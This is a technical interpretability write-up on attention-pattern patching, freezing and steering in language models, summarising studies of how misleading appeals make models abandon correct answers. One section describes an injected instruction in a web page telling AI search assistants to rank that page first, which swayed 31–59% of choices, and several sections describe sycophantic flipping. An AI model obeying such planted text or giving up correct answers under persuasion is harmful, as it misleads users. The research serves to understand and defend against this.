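| Starting logit difference | No change | Replay | Upstream change, frozen patterns | Upstream change, recomputed patterns |
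|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| **8** | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.018 |

From a start of 2, replay reproduces 98% of the change in probability and freezing removes 2%. From a start of 8, replay reproduces 12% and freezing removes 88%. The patterns contribute the same amount in both cases, but either route alone is enough to change the answer from a start of 2, while both are needed from a start of 8.

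### Models that give up a correct answer

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* uses both tests to study why models abandon a correct answer after reading a misleading appeal. Its main task has 489 factual questions with four answer choices each. Each question has nine appeals for the same wrong answer, which rely on logic, credibility or emotion. The appeal comes before the answer choices, and the clean version of the prompt has a neutral sentence in its place. Both versions include an instruction to put factual accuracy before agreement with the user.

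The experimenters tested Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (12 billion), OLMo-2 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). Of the questions a model answered correctly without an appeal, adding an appeal produced a wrong answer on 34% for Gemma and up to 63% for OLMo.

In a second task, the model picks the best of four web pages for a search query. The altered prompt adds an instruction to one page for AI search assistants to rank that page first. The instruction changed 31% to 59% of the choices, depending on the model.

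The patching experiments on the factual task used only cases in which the appeal had moved the model to the intended wrong answer and the model preferred its chosen answer by at least 10 percentage points both before and after the appeal. Llama had 277 such cases, from 64 questions. The results therefore describe successful persuasion rather than the effect of an average appeal.

### Patching the decision heads

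The experimenters first replaced each head's output in the persuasive run with its output from the clean run. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. In Llama, patching head L17H24 (layer 17, head 24) raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, and patching the next best head raised it by 12 points. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* calls such heads decision heads. Llama, Gemma and OLMo have one each, and Qwen has two.

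Giving L17H24 only its clean attention pattern, while keeping the values from the persuasive run, raised the probability by 42.10 points, 89% of the gain from replacing its whole output. The table shows the corresponding gains for all five heads, in percentage points. For the web task, the gains measure how far the model returns to the page it chose without the added text.

| Decision head | Facts: whole output | Facts: pattern only | Web pages: whole output | Web pages: pattern only |
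|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama L17H24** | 47.3 | 42.1 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| **Gemma L29H11** | 65.7 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| **OLMo L18H19** | 36.4 | 27.1 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| **Qwen L24H29** | 28.4 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| **Qwen L24H31** | 36.1 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

Qwen's whole-output figures for the web task come from a rerun. For the other three models, the rerun gave almost the same results as the first run.

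The pattern-only effect is 70% to 89% of the whole-output effect on the factual task and 83% to 102% on the web task. Some of this difference may come from the patches. On the factual task, the patch covers only attention to the answer choices, so it excludes any change in how much a head attends to the appeal. On the web task, the patch also covers attention to the documents.

Using the correct answer's logit instead of its probability raises the range on the factual task to between 79% and 95%.

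Patching one head at a time also understates the combined effect of Qwen's two heads. In the rerun of the factual task, patching their outputs separately gained 28 and 36 points, but patching both at once gained 80. Patching only one head leaves the other still favoring the wrong answer.

### From a name in the appeal to the attention pattern

A pattern-only patch shows that the changed pattern matters, but not what changed it. To find the cause, the experimenters replaced the name of the wrong answer in each appeal with a general phrase. For example, in an appeal that praises Christopher Columbus as a navigator, "Christopher Columbus" becomes "A person". They kept the replacements that made the model return to the correct answer.

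They then copied the output of one attention layer at a time between the two versions of the prompt, but only at the tokens of the answer choices. Copying from the persuasive prompt into the anonymized one should make the model more likely to give the wrong answer, and copying the other way should restore the correct one. The strongest effects generally came from layers several steps before the decision heads.

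The experimenters used replay and freezing to measure how much of these effects passed through the decision heads' attention. Replay was especially useful because two thirds of the anonymized prompts had a different number of tokens from the originals. The answer choices still corresponded, so they could patch the answer-choice tokens, record the resulting attention patterns, and replay them on the same prompt.

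The study compared the decision heads with auxiliary heads, chosen from the same part of the model for their large effects in the first search. Llama has four auxiliary heads, Gemma and OLMo have one each, and Qwen has none. Replaying the decision heads' patterns reproduced a substantial part of the upstream effect, and freezing them removed a substantial part of it. The auxiliary heads alone generally had smaller effects in both tests. Using both groups usually increased the effects, though the amount varied with the model and the direction of the patch. The study plots these results layer by layer and gives no overall percentage.

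The comparison is slightly uneven for Llama. Two of its auxiliary heads are in layer 15, so they can't pass on a change that enters at layer 15 or 16, while the decision head in layer 17 can.

Replay and freezing agree in direction, which is good evidence that the decision heads' attention accounts for much of the effect. But they test only the part of persuasion that depends on naming the wrong answer, and only in cases where removing the name was enough to restore the correct answer.

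Direction matters more for the heads that produce the upstream change. The experimenters picked eight earlier heads in each model that read the appeal, and copied their outputs at the answer choices together. These percentages show how much of the difference in the correct answer's probability between the two prompts each patch closed:

| Model | Persuasive outputs into anonymized prompt | Anonymized outputs into persuasive prompt |
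|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 72% | 46% |
| **Gemma** | 12% | 63% |
| **OLMo** | 66% | 55% |
| **Qwen** | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, these heads are mostly necessary for the appeal to work but far from sufficient. In Llama, they are closer to sufficient than to necessary.

### The same feature in keys and in values

The decision heads read the answer choices mainly at the line break that ends each one. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* approximates their attention scores with one direction $u_q$ for the last token $T$, where the model answers, and one direction $u_k$ for the tokens it can read:

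$$s_{Tj} \approx c\,(u_q \cdot x_T)(u_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant. The factor $u_q \cdot x_T$ is the same for every answer choice, and it was positive on all test prompts. In this approximation, the query affects how sharply the head concentrates its attention, but only the keys determine which choice comes first. The approximation is imperfect, since only 64% to 83% of the three tokens with the highest scores were also in its top three.

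To test the key-side direction, the experimenters removed it from all the keys that the decision heads read, then added it strongly to the key of one answer choice. They left the queries and values unchanged. Each of the four choices was the target in turn, so an intervention with no effect on the answer would match the target 25% of the time. With the feature in the keys, the models picked the target in 56% to 90% of cases on the factual task and 61% to 72% on the web task. Steering the values along the same feature, with the attention weights fixed, gave 25.0% for every model on both tasks. Random directions in the keys also gave about 25%.

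This control shows that the feature acts through the keys, but not that the values are unimportant, because the feature was chosen for its effect on attention scores. The values carry the identity of each answer choice in other directions, and changing those directions could well change the answer.

### From copying to rerouting

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* concludes that persuasion mainly works by rerouting the decision heads' attention. These heads copy whichever answer choice they attend to, so redirecting their attention is enough to change the answer. The evidence is stronger for some premises of this argument than for others.

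One premise is that the heads copy the answer rather than compute it. In Llama, the tokens of the four answer choices already form four separate clusters in the directions that L17H24's OV circuit reads. Passing each cluster's average through the OV circuit gives a vector that points in almost the same direction as the head's output for that answer, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This match varies in strength among the other heads.

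A causal test supports the same conclusion. Replacing only the part of L17H24's output that lies in the three dimensions separating the answers raised the correct answer's probability by 50 points, compared with 47 for replacing the whole output. Replacing everything else had almost no effect. The head therefore influences the prediction almost entirely through which answer its output indicates.

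The argument also depends on the appeal leaving the copied content largely intact. The answer choices come after the appeal, so their values could change with it. The pattern-only patch is good evidence that the content stays largely intact, because the heads still write an output that favors the correct answer when the clean pattern is combined with the values from the persuasive run. The remaining 5 points in Llama don't measure the effect of the values alone, since the cross term also contributes to them.

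It is a stronger claim that rerouting these heads explains persuasion in the model as a whole. A further experiment gives a better estimate, using appeals that describe the wrong answer without naming it ("the Father of History" in place of "Herodotus"). Such appeals still worked, though less often. The experimenters restored how each decision head divides its attention among the answer choices, and compared the gain with the total probability that the correct answer had lost:

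| Decision head | Share of the head's whole-output effect | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama L17H24** | 92% | 62% |
| **Gemma L29H11** | 91% | 66% |
| **OLMo L18H19** | 80% | 45% |
| **Qwen L24H29** | 77% | 28% |
| **Qwen L24H31** | 83% | 29% |

In Llama, L17H24's attention pattern accounts for 92% of the head's effect on the answer and 62% of the persuasion. The remaining 38% of the persuasion does not have to come from values, because other heads may also change where they attend.

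The last premise concerns how the appeal changes attention. The key-side experiments support a route through the answer choices, but there may be another route. Chen, Ying and colleagues (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, 2026) studied a related case, in which a user says "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the last token's residual stream with its state from a run without the opinion. The replacement began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, although the model does not retrieve its answer until layer 17.

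Some information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does. From there, it can change which answer choice a later head attends to only through that head's query. Chen and colleagues patched whole residual streams and whole head outputs, so they did not test this route directly. The approximation for the decision heads excludes this route because under it the query can't change which choice ranks first. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different kinds of prompts, so both routes may exist. When Gupta and colleagues compared OLMo-2-7B before and after reinforcement learning, exchanging only the queries accounted for 54% to 57% of the change in susceptibility to a suggested answer, and exchanging only the keys accounted for 22% to 24%.

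Training the decision heads' keys can also make the models harder to persuade. A small correction to these keys raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their decisions on clean factual questions. The same training on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This shows that the keys can control the outcome, but a correction can work without reversing the original cause.

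### The limit to multiple choice

The answer in all of these experiments is a letter, so copying a pointer to one of the four listed choices is enough to answer completely. When a model writes its own answer, there are no listed choices to attend to, and a head that copies such pointers may have nothing to select.

The decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. In a test without persuasion, the experimenters paired an ambiguous story with a version that contained enough information to answer a question about the story. Copying L17H24's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one produced the correct answer in 45% of 500 cases, more often than copying any other head's output in Llama. Gemma's decision head also ranked first among that model's heads. Persuasion seems to use a general mechanism for choosing among listed answers.

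Evidence from open questions is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten early heads that mattered most for carrying a user's opinion on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten on open trivia questions, which suggests that the earlier part of the process carries over. However, Gupta and colleagues had much less success with heads they had found on multiple-choice questions. On open trivia questions, resetting these heads reversed 15.6% of the wrong answers that a user's belief had caused in Gemma-2-2b, compared with at most 7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, resetting them reversed 4 of 56 such answers, one more than the best random set.

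### Freezing later heads

Gupta and colleagues studied four kinds of misleading cues: a suggested answer, a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong answer. They looked for heads that could reverse a flip, a case where the model answers correctly without the cue but follows the cue when it is included. To test a head, they replaced its output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the cue.

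Eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of flips in three models, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The strongest head in Llama-3.1-8B was L17H24, the same position as the decision head in the earlier Llama-3. In OLMo-2-7B, both studies identified L18H19.

They divided the important heads into readers, which attend most often to the letter of the suggested option, and writers, which usually attend elsewhere but have large effects on the answer. In Gemma-2-2b they tested whether the readers act through the writers, using three heads of each kind and 76 flips:

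| Heads reset to their outputs without the cue | Flips reversed | Flips reversed with writers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Three readers** | 17 | 1 |
| **Three random heads from the same layers** | 10 | 3 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the path from readers to writers is not specific to the readers, because the writers also pass on most of the random heads' effect. The control uses only one random set, but it is enough to rule out the specific connection that the top row alone would suggest.

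This experiment freezes the writers' whole outputs at their values from the run with the cue, whereas the persuasion study freezes only attention patterns. This experiment therefore can't show whether the readers change where the writers attend or what the writers read there. The controls also differ. Replacing the readers with random heads tests whether the effect depends on the readers being the source of the change, while replacing the decision heads with auxiliary heads tests whether it depends on the decision heads passing the change on. The decision heads' response to legitimate evidence suggests that they might pass on many other upstream changes too.

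### Scaling attention to a cue

Gupta and colleagues also adjusted attention without taking patterns from another run. They added $\log\lambda$ to the attention score of every token in the cue, which multiplies its weight by $\lambda$ before the softmax makes the weights sum to one again. If a head gives the cue a total weight of $\alpha$, its new weight is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{1 - \alpha + \lambda\alpha}$$

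With $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 falls to 0.09, but a weight of 0.9 falls only to 0.47. Heads that attend mostly to the cue therefore keep more than a tenth of their attention to it.

In Gemma-2-2b, this setting removed about three quarters of both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 questions of each kind, it removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit. Like attention knockout, scaling does not separate patterns from values the way replay does.

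A more precise experiment compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the reader heads in one version of a model attended to the suggested letter about as often as those in the other. In Tulu-3-8B, adjusting the three reader heads directly moved the model's susceptibility no closer to the other version's. In OLMo-2-7B, it closed 36% to 37% of the difference, compared with at most 15% for random heads in the same layers. Scaling attention in the six layers below the readers closed nearly all of the difference in Tulu and 75% to 92% in OLMo. Both interventions changed the readers' attention, so in Tulu this change is not enough to explain the behavior.

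Random layers were not a fair control for this, because scaling attention there barely changed the readers' attention. The exchange of complete attention patterns between the two versions had better controls. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six middle layers should have more than twice the effect of any control. Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers closed 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. A second round used 20 new random sets for each pair of models and excluded the layers of the readers, the writer and the middle band. Each set closed less than 30% of the difference in both directions.

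In Tulu, exchanging the patterns in layer 17 alone closed 64% to 68% of the difference, exchanging those in the six middle layers closed 72% to 73%, and exchanging all seven together closed 88% to 89%. The separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect, so they must overlap, probably because new patterns in the middle layers also change where the heads in layer 17 attend. Holding the layer 17 patterns fixed while exchanging those in the middle layers would show how much of the middle layers' effect comes from this change.

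## How much of an effect survives frozen attention

The persuasion experiments held the patterns of one or two heads fixed. An experimenter can also freeze every attention pattern after a patch. As with pattern-preserving ablation, the pattern share is the fraction of the effect that freezing removes. *Whose Effect Is It?* measures this share for patches at thousands of places in six small models.

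### Patching the whole state

The models are GPT-2 small, three Pythia models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with between 124 million and 1 billion parameters. The 78 tasks use pairs of sentences that call for different next words. For example, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" should end in "great". Its partner has a negative adjective and verb and should end in "terrible". Many of the tasks test grammar, and others require a sentiment, a fact about a city or the right name.

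A place is the last token of one phrase at one layer. The experimenters patch the entire residual stream at each place twice, first with all later attention patterns recomputed and then with those patterns frozen at their base-run values. Effects are measured in units of $T$, the change in the logit difference when the model reads the source sentence instead of the base sentence. For example, patching "cherished" at layer 10 in Qwen changes the logit difference by about 0.1 $T$.

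Across all models and tasks, there were 18,221 places that the difference between the two sentences could reach. When attention was frozen, 90% of the effect summed over these places survived, so the pattern share was about 10%.

This looks very different from the persuasion result, where a decision head's attention pattern alone reproduced most of that head's effect. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A persuasive appeal leaves the four answer choices unchanged and changes which of them the head attends to. In most of these sentence pairs, a word changes but the structure stays the same, so a later head can attend to the same token and get different information from it.

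### A direction that does more than the whole state

The main subject of the study is a method that patches only part of the state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in the residual stream that carries a concept, such as sentiment or grammatical number. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the states of the base and source runs at one place, and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for their difference. For a direction $d$ of length one, the patch is

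$$h_b \;\to\; h_b + (d \cdot \Delta)\, d$$

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is 896 numbers, and the patch changes one weighted combination of them. Gradient descent adjusts the direction $d$ on training pairs until the patched run favors the source run's answer as strongly as possible. The experimenters then test $d$ on new pairs.

DAS uses only part of the state, yet it had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places, with a median excess of 0.14 $T$. At "cherished" in layer 10, the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 $T$ and the learned direction by 0.86 $T$.

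For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the runs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction at 22.5° to $\Delta$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The 22.5° patch moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ.

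This training method rewards a larger effect without limit, so it favors directions whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole state at the same place. When the experimenters instead trained directions to match the whole-state effect, the resulting effects were close to it. The excess therefore comes mostly from the training objective, although the patched model's output does move further.

An earlier result on sentiment shows why the comparison needs error bars. Tigges et al. (2024), one source of the freezing technique, reported that a DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when patched at every token of a layer. Patching all of the layer's states must give exactly 100%, because the rest of the model then computes the same thing as in the source run. A rerun with the original code gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% in that model could be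 chance.

### Freezing attention under a learned direction

Freezing the later attention patterns removed 39% of the summed effect of DAS, compared with 10% for the whole state. It removed 58% of the part of the DAS effect that exceeds the whole-state effect. By these figures, that excess is about 60% of the summed DAS effect.

Freezing attention removed the largest share of the summed effect of DAS, 75%, at places where the model itself seems to send nothing to the answer. At these 4,300 places, the learned direction had a positive effect, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another phrase at the same layer. Most of the DAS effects there are small, with a median of 0.04 $T$ and nine in ten below 0.43 $T$.

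Individual places vary a great deal. These are results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in units of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", and the "I" in the fifth row is the one before "cherished":

| Place | Whole state | DAS | DAS, patterns frozen | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"sweet", layer 2** | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3% |
| **"sweet", layer 8** | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 17% |
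| **"cherished", layer 10** | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 89% |
| **Last token, final layer** | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |
| **"I", layer 16** | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 88% |
| **"very", layer 12** | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 12% |

At "cherished", freezing attention returns the learned direction's effect to roughly that of the whole state. At "very", most of the direction's effect remains, even though the whole state has almost no effect there. "Very" is the last token, so a change there can reach the answer through that token's residual stream without passing through any attention head.

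Freezing only the last token's attention patterns removed 43% of the excess, about three quarters of what freezing every pattern removed. So most of the excess that depends on attention comes from the last token attending differently to earlier words.

The comparison is limited because the experimenters let attention change while training the directions and froze it only for the test. The 39% figure therefore describes directions whose training allowed them to act through attention. Training with frozen attention patterns might produce other directions that work through values.

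### How a direction can attract attention

A whole-state patch transfers everything that differs between the two runs, so it is not obvious how a part of it could change attention more. Proposition 8 in *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the reason. Consider a head at the last token, in the first layer that reads the patched state, and let $a$ be the gradient of its attention score for the patched token with respect to the state there. For small changes, the two patches change this score by

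$$\text{whole state: } a \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction } d\text{: } (a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If the head's query–key circuit doesn't respond to the difference between the runs, then $a \cdot \Delta = 0$ and the whole-state patch leaves the attention weight alone. The second expression can still be large. Its maximum over all directions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a \cdot \Delta + \lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

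which occurs when $d$ lies halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$.

For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $a = (0, 12)$, so the runs differ only on the first coordinate and the head's score depends only on the second. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $a$ is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patching along it moves the state by $(0.5, 0.5)$. This raises the score by 6, which is enough to increase a token's attention weight from 1% to 80%. The whole-state patch would leave that weight at 1% because it doesn't change the second coordinate.

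The softmax makes this effect one-sided. Swapping the base and source runs changes the sign of $\Delta$, so the same direction lowers the score by about 6. The weight then falls from 1% to almost zero, which barely changes the head's output because the head was already getting very little from that token.

The movie review has this asymmetry. In one training run, the direction at "cherished" raised the last token's attention to the verb on the 50 test pairs with a negative source sentence and lowered it on the 50 pairs with a positive one. On the positive-source pairs, it moved the answer by only 0.03 $T$. The average of 0.86 $T$ over all pairs and three training runs therefore combines a strong effect for negative sources with almost no effect for positive ones.

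The proposition shows that a learned direction can create attention, but it predicts poorly where this happens. It covers only the first layer that reads the patched state. In the movie review, no head in that layer raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02, and the head that the study illustrates is one layer later. Across the models, excluding the name task, the first layer contained the largest rise at only 36% to 66% of places before the last token. When the experimenters used the proposition to predict which places would lose the most under freezing, it did no better than simple measures such as the size of $\Delta$ or the original attention weight.

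### Grammar tasks that disagree

The pattern share of DAS depends more on the task than on the model. The largest shares come from two kinds of grammar test, negative polarity and filler–gap. In negative polarity sentences, a word such as "ever" needs an earlier word such as "no", so "No senator has ever" is fine but "The senator has ever" is not. In filler–gap sentences, a word such as "what" creates a gap later, as in "I know what she bought", where "bought" has no object after it. Agreement tasks ask for a verb that matches a singular or plural subject.

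| Task | Share of the DAS effect that freezing removed (range of medians across six models) |
|---|---|
| **Negative polarity and filler–gap** | 57–72% |
| **Agreement** | 16–26% |
| **Sentiment, facts and names** | 19–30% |

The ranges for the two kinds of grammar task are far apart. The experimenters found the same ordering on a second set of sentences, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain the gap. They leave open which property of a task is responsible.

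One negative polarity task in Pythia-1b shows how a learned direction can differ from the model's own route. In whole-state patching, the information about "No" or "The" has the most influence at that word itself through layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. DAS has its largest effects at the first word until layer 8. From layer 6, patching the DAS direction there moves the answer by 1.1 to 1.4 $T$, while patching the whole state moves it by at most 0.06 $T$. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. By this stage the model has already moved the information to later words, and the learned direction seems to work by making later heads attend to a word they would otherwise mostly ignore.

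The models are much more alike. Averaged over tasks, between 47% and 56% of the excess ran through attention in each of the six models. The study also covers three grammar tasks in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the fraction was 61% to 71%, against 57% to 72% for the small models on the same tasks. The fraction appears to increase with size if the large models' figures are compared with the small models' overall figures, but that increase comes from the choice of tasks.

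The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. The range of 47% to 56% comes from measuring what fraction of the total DAS effect each place loses under freezing, then applying that fraction to the place's excess. Computing the excess with and without freezing and subtracting gives 56% to 66% from the same runs. The two ranges differ because freezing need not remove the same proportion of the excess as of the rest of the effect.

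### What a sum over places hides

The 90% for whole-state patches combines the effects at very different places, including some where the whole effect must survive. At the last token of the final layer, no attention follows the patch, so freezing attention can't remove any of the effect. Each combination of model and task includes one such place, and patching it always has an effect of exactly $T$, ten times the effect at "cherished". If these places supplied a fifth of the summed effect, for instance, 87.5% of the effect at the other places would survive.

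The effect of freezing attention is less clear-cut for patches at earlier layers of the last token. Such a patch can reach the answer through the token's own residual stream, but it also changes the queries of every later head at that token. How much of its effect survives depends on whether those heads still have information to retrieve.

On the name task, the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name from the second "John" to the last token, where it steers the name movers' attention. If we patch at the second "John" and freeze all later attention patterns, most of the effect of changing the repeated name's position should disappear. If we instead patch the residual stream after the name movers have written their answer into it, freezing should remove almost nothing. The pattern share for the same behavior would then be near 100% at one place and near zero at another, and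 an average would mainly reflect how many places of each kind the experimenters included.

A sum also counts the same information repeatedly. If a plural subject leaves a trace in the residual stream at one token for ten layers, patching every second layer measures that trace five times, while information that a later head picks up quickly is counted only once or twice. The longer-lasting information isn't necessarily more important for the answer. The total of 90% is good evidence that whole-state patches usually work without rerouting attention, but it doesn't measure the share of these models' grammar or sentiment judgments that flows through values.

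Other summaries of the same kind of data give lower figures for the learned directions. One summary covers the 29 tasks of CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical information, and uses only the phrase where DAS worked best in each layer. Freezing attention then removed a median of 21% to 40% of DAS's excess, depending on the model. This selection leaves out many places where the effect is weak and depends almost entirely on attention.

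### Vectors that act through values

Steering vectors are fixed vectors added to a model's activations, without a source run. Like whole-state patches, they keep most of their effect when attention is frozen. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that freezing all attention scores in three models reduced the vectors' effect by only 8.83% on average.

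Vectors that make a model perform a task seem to act through values as well, though the evidence is less direct. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector $\theta$ and added it to the residual stream at the last token, in place of the worked examples that usually show a model what to do, such as naming a country's capital. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with just under 80% with eight examples in the prompt.

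Adding $\theta$ shifts the value that each later head reads at the last token. If the attention weights stay constant and one ignores normalization, head $h$ then adds $W_O^h W_V^h \theta$ to its output, multiplied by the weight that the last token gives to itself. Yang and colleagues left out this weight and summed over all later heads:

$$\theta_{\text{OV}} = \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, \theta$$

They rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and added it at the original layer in place of $\theta$. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of the other seven models, but failed in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-70B. A vector built the same way from the MLPs recovered much less, and combining the two gave no further improvement.

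The successful reconstructions support a role for the OV circuits, but they don't measure how much of the effect runs through attention patterns. The vector $\theta$ enters the last token's query as well as its value, and the formula omits the query route. The reconstructed vector then passes through the later layers with all attention patterns free to change, so it could work partly by redirecting attention. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the remaining gap in accuracy to such distortions of attention.

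A second experiment removed the 10% of later heads with the largest estimated influence on the correct answer. In all eight models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random heads. This result is more consistent than the reconstruction result, but the experiment removes each head's whole output, so it can't separate the query–key and output–value circuits. The direct test would be to add the original $\theta$ while holding every later attention pattern at its value from the run without $\theta$.

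### Steering that has to move attention

The result reverses when the vector goes into a head's query instead of the residual stream. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study this form of steering. With a vector $r$ and a strength $\lambda$, the head's scores become

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The keys and values at this head are unchanged. Shifting every score equally doesn't change the attention pattern, so the vector can affect the head's output only by changing some keys' scores relative to others. Freezing the steered head's pattern would therefore remove the entire effect, for any model or task.

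Luo and colleagues ran an approximate version of that test. They found the directions in which a head's keys vary most on ordinary reasoning and retrieval problems, and removed those directions from $r$. Removing enough of them to cover just 20% of the variation eliminated most of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but the model also recovered the accuracy it had lost to steering on science, common-sense and math questions. The attention shifts that improved truthfulness were therefore closely tied to those that lowered accuracy on the other questions.

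The steering effect could be partly separated from the damage to other abilities. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention, and steering tended to draw attention away from them. Luo and colleagues designed a correction that mainly suppresses this movement in the heads most prone to it. Attention can still shift freely among the important tokens and among the rest. The correction kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage by a factor of five to seven.

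These findings are compatible with the result that freezing attention only slightly weakens the effect of vectors in the residual stream. Such a vector enters queries, keys, values and MLPs, so blocking one route leaves others open. A vector in the query can change the head's output only through the head's attention pattern. Even then, the share of the effect attributed to patterns depends on which patterns the experimenter freezes. Freezing the steered heads' own patterns removes the whole effect, but if only later heads' patterns are frozen, the steered heads' altered output can still reach the answer through values.

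## Why the parts need not add up to the whole

The effects of a pattern-only patch and a value-only patch may not sum to the effect of patching both, because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values. The effects of patching separate heads may not sum for a similar reason. If one head redirects a later head's attention, this has an effect only if the later head's values at the new position differ from those at the old one. That depends on the rest of the prompt, so the same patch can have a large effect in one run and none in another.

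### A redirecting head in two contexts

Suppose that an earlier head in GPT-2 small shifts a name mover's attention from equal weights on two names to weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the prompt about Mary and John, attending only to "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference and attending only to "John" would subtract 3, so the earlier head raises the difference by $(0.9 - 0.1) \times 3 = 2.4$. In a corrupted prompt with unrelated names, the name mover has no "Mary" or "John" to copy, so the same shift in attention does not change the difference between their logits. Removing the earlier head's output from the clean run therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.4, while adding it to the corrupted run has no effect.

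Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence with definitions from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes that produce it. Write $Y(p, h)$ for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ with one head's output taken from prompt $h$. Then

$$\text{PIE} = Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

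$$\text{NIE} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$$

Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction (INT) is the part of the head's effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the example, the PIE is 0, and the NIE and INT are both 2.4.

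The interaction can also be written as

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^T\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the head writes, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear, as it is in an attention-only model when all four runs use the same frozen attention patterns and normalization factors.

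### Ranks on the name task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted versions. These are the results for some of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, with each head's rank in brackets:

| Head | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9.9, name mover** | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
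| **9.6, name mover** | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| **8.6, S-inhibition** | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| **5.5, induction** | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| **3.0, duplicate token** | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| **4.11, previous token** | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |

Noising and denoising rank the heads in the table in nearly opposite orders. The name movers write the answer themselves, so they have a large effect even in the corrupted run. The other heads help to direct the name movers' attention. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. The top 26 under denoising includes only one of these nine, head 5.5, in 19th place.

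Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low PIEs to the absence of a repeated name in the corrupted prompt. The absence of the answers from that prompt probably also contributes. Even if a patched head redirects a name mover there, the name mover has no "Mary" to copy. A near-zero denoising effect is therefore weak evidence against a head that redirects attention, unless the corrupted prompt still contains the content that later heads need to find. The persuasion experiments met this condition because both versions of each prompt listed the same four answers.

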